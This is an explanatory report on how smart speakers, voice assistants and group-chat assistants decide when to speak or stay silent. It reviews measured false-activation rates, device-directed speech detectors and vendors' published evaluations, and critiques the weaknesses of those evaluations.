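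Testing for a much lower rate takes many hours of audio. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of f per hour, the chance of hearing none in T hours is e^(−fT). This falls to 5% when fT is about 3, so a developer would need 48 hours of representative recordings with no false alarms to be reasonably confident of no more than one per 16-hour day. The natural recordings for Audio-Interaction last about two hours. Even if the model had raised no false alarms in them, a rate of 1.5 an hour, or 24 per 16-hour day, would still have been possible.

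## What deployed voice and group-chat assistants show

Smart speakers have had to stay silent in people's homes for most of the day since Amazon introduced the Echo in 2014. They do this by responding only after they detect a *wake word*, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", so in effect the user decides when they should speak. This works well for requests, but it rules out unprompted help, such as correcting someone's mistake. Newer products leave more of the decision to a model.

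### Wake words and accidental activation

A small program on the speaker listens continuously for the wake word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined the software of a first-generation Echo and found that this program scores audio between 0 and 1. A score above 0.57 activates the speaker. The threshold falls to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or handling a call, presumably because its own sound makes the wake word harder to recognise. The lower threshold reduces missed requests but increases false activations.

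Once activated, the Echo lights up and sends the audio to Amazon, where a more powerful recogniser checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, the light goes out within a second or two and the user hears nothing. About half of the accidental activations got past this kind of second check, though Microsoft's let through only 8 of 197.

The second check can cancel a false activation, but it usually doesn't receive requests that the small program missed. Xiaomi's speaker appeared to be an exception, uploading audio that nearly activated it so that the cloud could reverse the device's decision. This could recover missed requests, but the speaker's light stayed off, so people had no sign that their speech was leaving the home.

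Two teams measured how often smart speakers activate by mistake. Schönherr and colleagues played 312 hours of television, news, read speech and dinner-party conversation to 11 speakers. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours from 12 television series to seven. Both teams played everything at least twice and counted the distinct places where a speaker lit up without anyone saying its wake word. The table divides some of these counts by the hours of audio. Because the counts combine all the playings, the rates for a single playing would be lower.

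| Wake word and speaker | Schönherr and colleagues, per hour | Dubois and colleagues, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Siri", Apple HomePod | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| "Echo", Amazon Echo Dot | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| "Cortana", Harman Kardon Invoke | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The HomePod's two rates differ by a factor of 13. This is probably in part because Schönherr and colleagues counted an activation only if it happened again in at least one of ten replays, and the HomePod's activations were less repeatable than those of Amazon's and Google's speakers. The type of audio also mattered. The Cortana speaker activated by mistake once in 24 hours of dinner parties, the recordings closest to ordinary home life, and about 16 times per 24 hours of the other material, in which people spoke more.

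Dubois and colleagues report a higher headline figure, up to 0.95 false activations an hour. This is probably the rate for one speaker during its worst series, since none of their speakers came near it over the full 134 hours. At 0.4 an hour, a speaker beside a television that is on five hours a day would activate by mistake about twice a day. Most of these activations would last a few seconds, and a light is less disruptive than a spoken reply.

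The measurements are of devices from 2019 and 2020. They cover only one of the two errors, because neither team measured how often a smart speaker failed to respond to its wake word.

### Detecting speech meant for the device

Saying the wake word before every request is tedious, so after "Computer, play music", a user would rather just say "reduce the volume". To allow this, the assistant has to recognise *device-directed speech*, speech meant for it and not for another person in the room. It can use the same ability to reject false activations that got past the wake-word detector.

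*Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018) describes an Amazon detector for speech addressed to a device. It uses the sound of the utterance, the speech recogniser's best guess at the words, and measures of how well the recogniser processed them. Ordinary conversation tends to match the recogniser's models poorly, so a poor match suggests that the speaker was not addressing the device. The researchers trained the detector on 350,000 recorded utterances, of which 200,000 were device-directed. One example of speech not meant for the device is "talk to alexa but we're talking to danny right now", which contains a wake word but no request.

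Wagner, Churchill and colleagues at Apple (2024) gave GPT-2 the same three kinds of input in *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*. They trained it on about 80,000 utterances, half of them directed at the device, to decide whether the user had addressed the assistant. Both teams report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the false-accept and false-reject rates are equal.

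| Input | Amazon, 2018 | Apple, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's signals only | 9.3% | 28.1% |
| Sound only | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Words only | 20.1% | 12.7% |
| All three | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| All three, with a larger GPT-2 and extra text for training | Not tested | 6.5% |

The two companies used different recordings, so comparing the columns doesn't show whose detector is better. Both companies got better results from combining the inputs than from using any one alone.

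Even an equal error rate of 5.2% would produce many unwanted replies, because most speech in a home is not meant for the assistant. Suppose a family says 1,000 utterances near a smart speaker in a day, and 20 of them are requests to it. At that error rate, the device would respond to 19 of the 20 requests and also to 51 of the other 980 utterances. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, a threshold strict enough to cut the unwanted replies to about one a day would make the device ignore 44% of the requests. The detector is therefore much better suited to the few seconds after a request, when another one is likely, than to listening all day without a wake word.

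*Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) presents a detector for speech addressed to a device, small enough to run on cheap hardware. Its false-trigger rate rose from 2.1% normally to 7.8% with a television on, and it mistook 15.9% of the device-directed speech for talk between people. Adding a camera raised the share of device-directed speech it caught from 83% to 93% and made its detections more precise.

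Poor transcripts also cause errors. In *M3V*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the carmaker NIO trained a detector for a full-duplex assistant that doesn't need repeated wake words. The detector takes into account how well the transcript matches the audio, and it outperformed human judges on utterances with recognition errors.

A recording doesn't always reveal whom the speaker was addressing, so it can be hard to determine whether the assistant should have responded. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Garg, Rudovic and colleagues (2022) faced this problem at Apple with accidental button presses, which involve no wake word. They trained on approximate labels and improved the equal error rate by 66% over a model that used audio alone.

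#### What users do next

Users' reactions can provide another kind of label. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a Samsung system that treats "stop" or "I didn't ask you" as a sign that the assistant should have stayed silent, and a repeated request as a sign that it should have responded. The system stores short descriptions of the conditions in which these errors occurred, such as the type of background noise, and gives them to a language model that judges whether later activations were intended.

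The researchers tested it on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators had labelled as unintended. The table covers the unintended activations and the 2,258 requests with background noise, unclear pronunciation or a similar problem. The threshold is how confident the model must be that an activation was unintended before it suppresses the reply.

| Model | Threshold | Unintended activations accepted | Requests suppressed |
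|---|---|---|---|
| Without stored errors | 0.85 | 44.7% | 21.0% |
| With stored errors | 0.85 | 56.8% | 6.8% |
| Without stored errors | 0.90 | 74.6% | 10.9% |
| With stored errors | 0.90 | 59.3% | 6.5% |

d′ is about 1.3 with the stored errors and at most 0.9 without them, so the model got better at telling intended activations from unintended ones. The gain may be smaller on new data, because some of the test cases had also supplied the stored errors. Even with the stored errors, the model accepted more than half of the unintended activations.

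Saraswat and colleagues also report 54% fewer errors on 180 cases from separate sessions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they selected only cases that the original model had got wrong, and a coin toss would have corrected about half of those.

Users' reactions don't reliably show whether an assistant should have stayed silent. A user may say "stop" because an answer was too long, even though they wanted one. Reactions also don't show when the assistant failed to offer unprompted help, such as a correction about the museum.

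### Google's option not to respond

Developers can build voice assistants on Google's Gemini models through the Live API. By default, the API uses voice activity detection to respond to audio automatically. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* also describes an option called *proactive audio*, which lets the model decide not to respond when what it hears isn't relevant.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* gives a different rule for the same option: the model responds only to queries directed to the device. The two rules give different results for Chloe's museum suggestion, because it is relevant to an assistant that has the opening hours, but she didn't direct it to the assistant. Neither document gives an error rate or indicates which rule better describes the model's behaviour.

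An earlier version of Google's guide listed support for the option in Gemini 2.5 Flash Live but not in the newer 3.1 Flash Live, so a developer who upgraded would have lost it.

Gemini 3.8 Live also lets developers choose what the model does when a search or another tool running in the background returns a result. The model can interrupt with the result, wait until the conversation is idle, or stay silent. Waiting resembles Horvitz's proposal to defer an action until it distracts the user less, except that the developer fixes the rule in advance.

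In an independent video test by Hong and colleagues, this model stayed quiet in most of the silent videos but rarely spoke when it should have. They did not design the test to evaluate proactive audio, so that feature's error rates remain unknown.

### GPT-Live

OpenAI has used a full-duplex model, GPT-Live, for ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI also says the model waits while users think and stays quiet if they ask it to.

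Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that GPT-Live drops the previous voice mode's separate turn detector, so the voice model itself controls the timing. Users still tap a button to start a session, so GPT-Live has to choose when to be silent during a conversation, but not outside one.

*ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, from The Decoder, reports that in OpenAI's own comparisons, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the previous voice mode in 75.7% of cases, and preferred the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini to that mode in 69.2%. The comparisons used matched conversations of five to ten minutes and also covered turn-taking and interruptions. These figures don't measure how often the models were correctly silent. People may have preferred GPT-Live-1 partly because it gives much better answers. At its highest setting, it scored 84.2%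 on a test of scientific reasoning, compared with 45.3% for the old mode.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports how the model handles disallowed content and emotional reliance, but not how often it speaks or stays silent at the wrong time. Uberti and Malkani also describe a test in which some real voice sessions went to both GPT-Live and the old system. They call it a "silent test" because users heard only the old system. It showed whether the servers could handle real traffic, not whether the model chose the right moments to speak.

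OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the language-learning company Speak found almost 80% fewer interruptions than with earlier turn-based systems, because the tutor gave learners more time to think. The announcement doesn't give the original rate, so we can't tell how often GPT-Live-1 still interrupts. An 80% reduction could be a fall from 50% of pauses to 10%, or from 5% to 1%. A tutor that waited longer before every reply would also interrupt less, and the announcement gives no figure for late or missing replies in Speak's evaluation.

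In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on *Full-Duplex-Bench*. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and the independent *DuplexAct* results cover only the older model.

OpenAI should be able to produce better figures. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice mode or dictation, and OpenAI could look for the reactions that Saraswat and colleagues used, such as "stop" or a repeated request. The estimates would be rough, but they would cover both kinds of error in everyday use. None of OpenAI's four publications on GPT-Live includes such an estimate.

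### Thinking Machines' interaction models

The start-up Thinking Machines puts more emphasis on speaking up. Its *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, presents a research preview of a model that takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and then generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. In an hour of listening, the model has 18,000 points at which to speak or stay silent. It can interject while the user is still talking, for example to correct a mistake if the user has asked for that.

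The company reports an average score of 77.8 on version 1.5 of *Full-Duplex-Bench*, compared with 39.0 to 54.3 for models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. This version tests two reasons to stay silent, background speech and remarks to other people. But it also includes interruptions and backchannels from the user, so the average doesn't show how often the model spoke when it should have stayed quiet.

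Thinking Machines built two further tests of whether a model speaks at the right time. In one example, the user asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds. An answer is correct only if its content and timing are both right. Every example calls for speech, so these tests don't measure how often the model would interrupt a user who wanted silence.

A third test, which the company adapted from a benchmark of questions about videos, checks whether the model stays quiet until the video provides the answer. A model that never speaks scores 25 out of 100, and wrong answers lose points, so a model that talks constantly can score even lower. All these results come from the company's own tests, not from everyday use.

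### ChatGPT in group chats

OpenAI also tried the text setting, in which several people share one chat with an assistant. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in four regions that November, and the company began extending it to users worldwide a week later. The announcement's first example was a weekend trip with friends, much like the one Ana, Ben and Chloe are planning.

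OpenAI said it had taught ChatGPT to follow the conversation and decide from the context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Members could ask for a reply by writing "ChatGPT" in a message and give it custom instructions for each group. ChatGPT could also react with an emoji, which works rather like a backchannel because it acknowledges a message without adding another for everyone to read.

Unwanted replies in these chats could also use up part of someone's allowance, because each reply counted towards the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering.

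OpenAI described the early feedback as positive but published no error rates with the announcement. Users have been unable to create or join group chats since 9 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Existing chats are read-only in the United Kingdom, but people elsewhere can still write in them for now. OpenAI says it wants a simpler product and does not mention the timing of replies, so the decision isn't evidence that ChatGPT spoke too often or too rarely.
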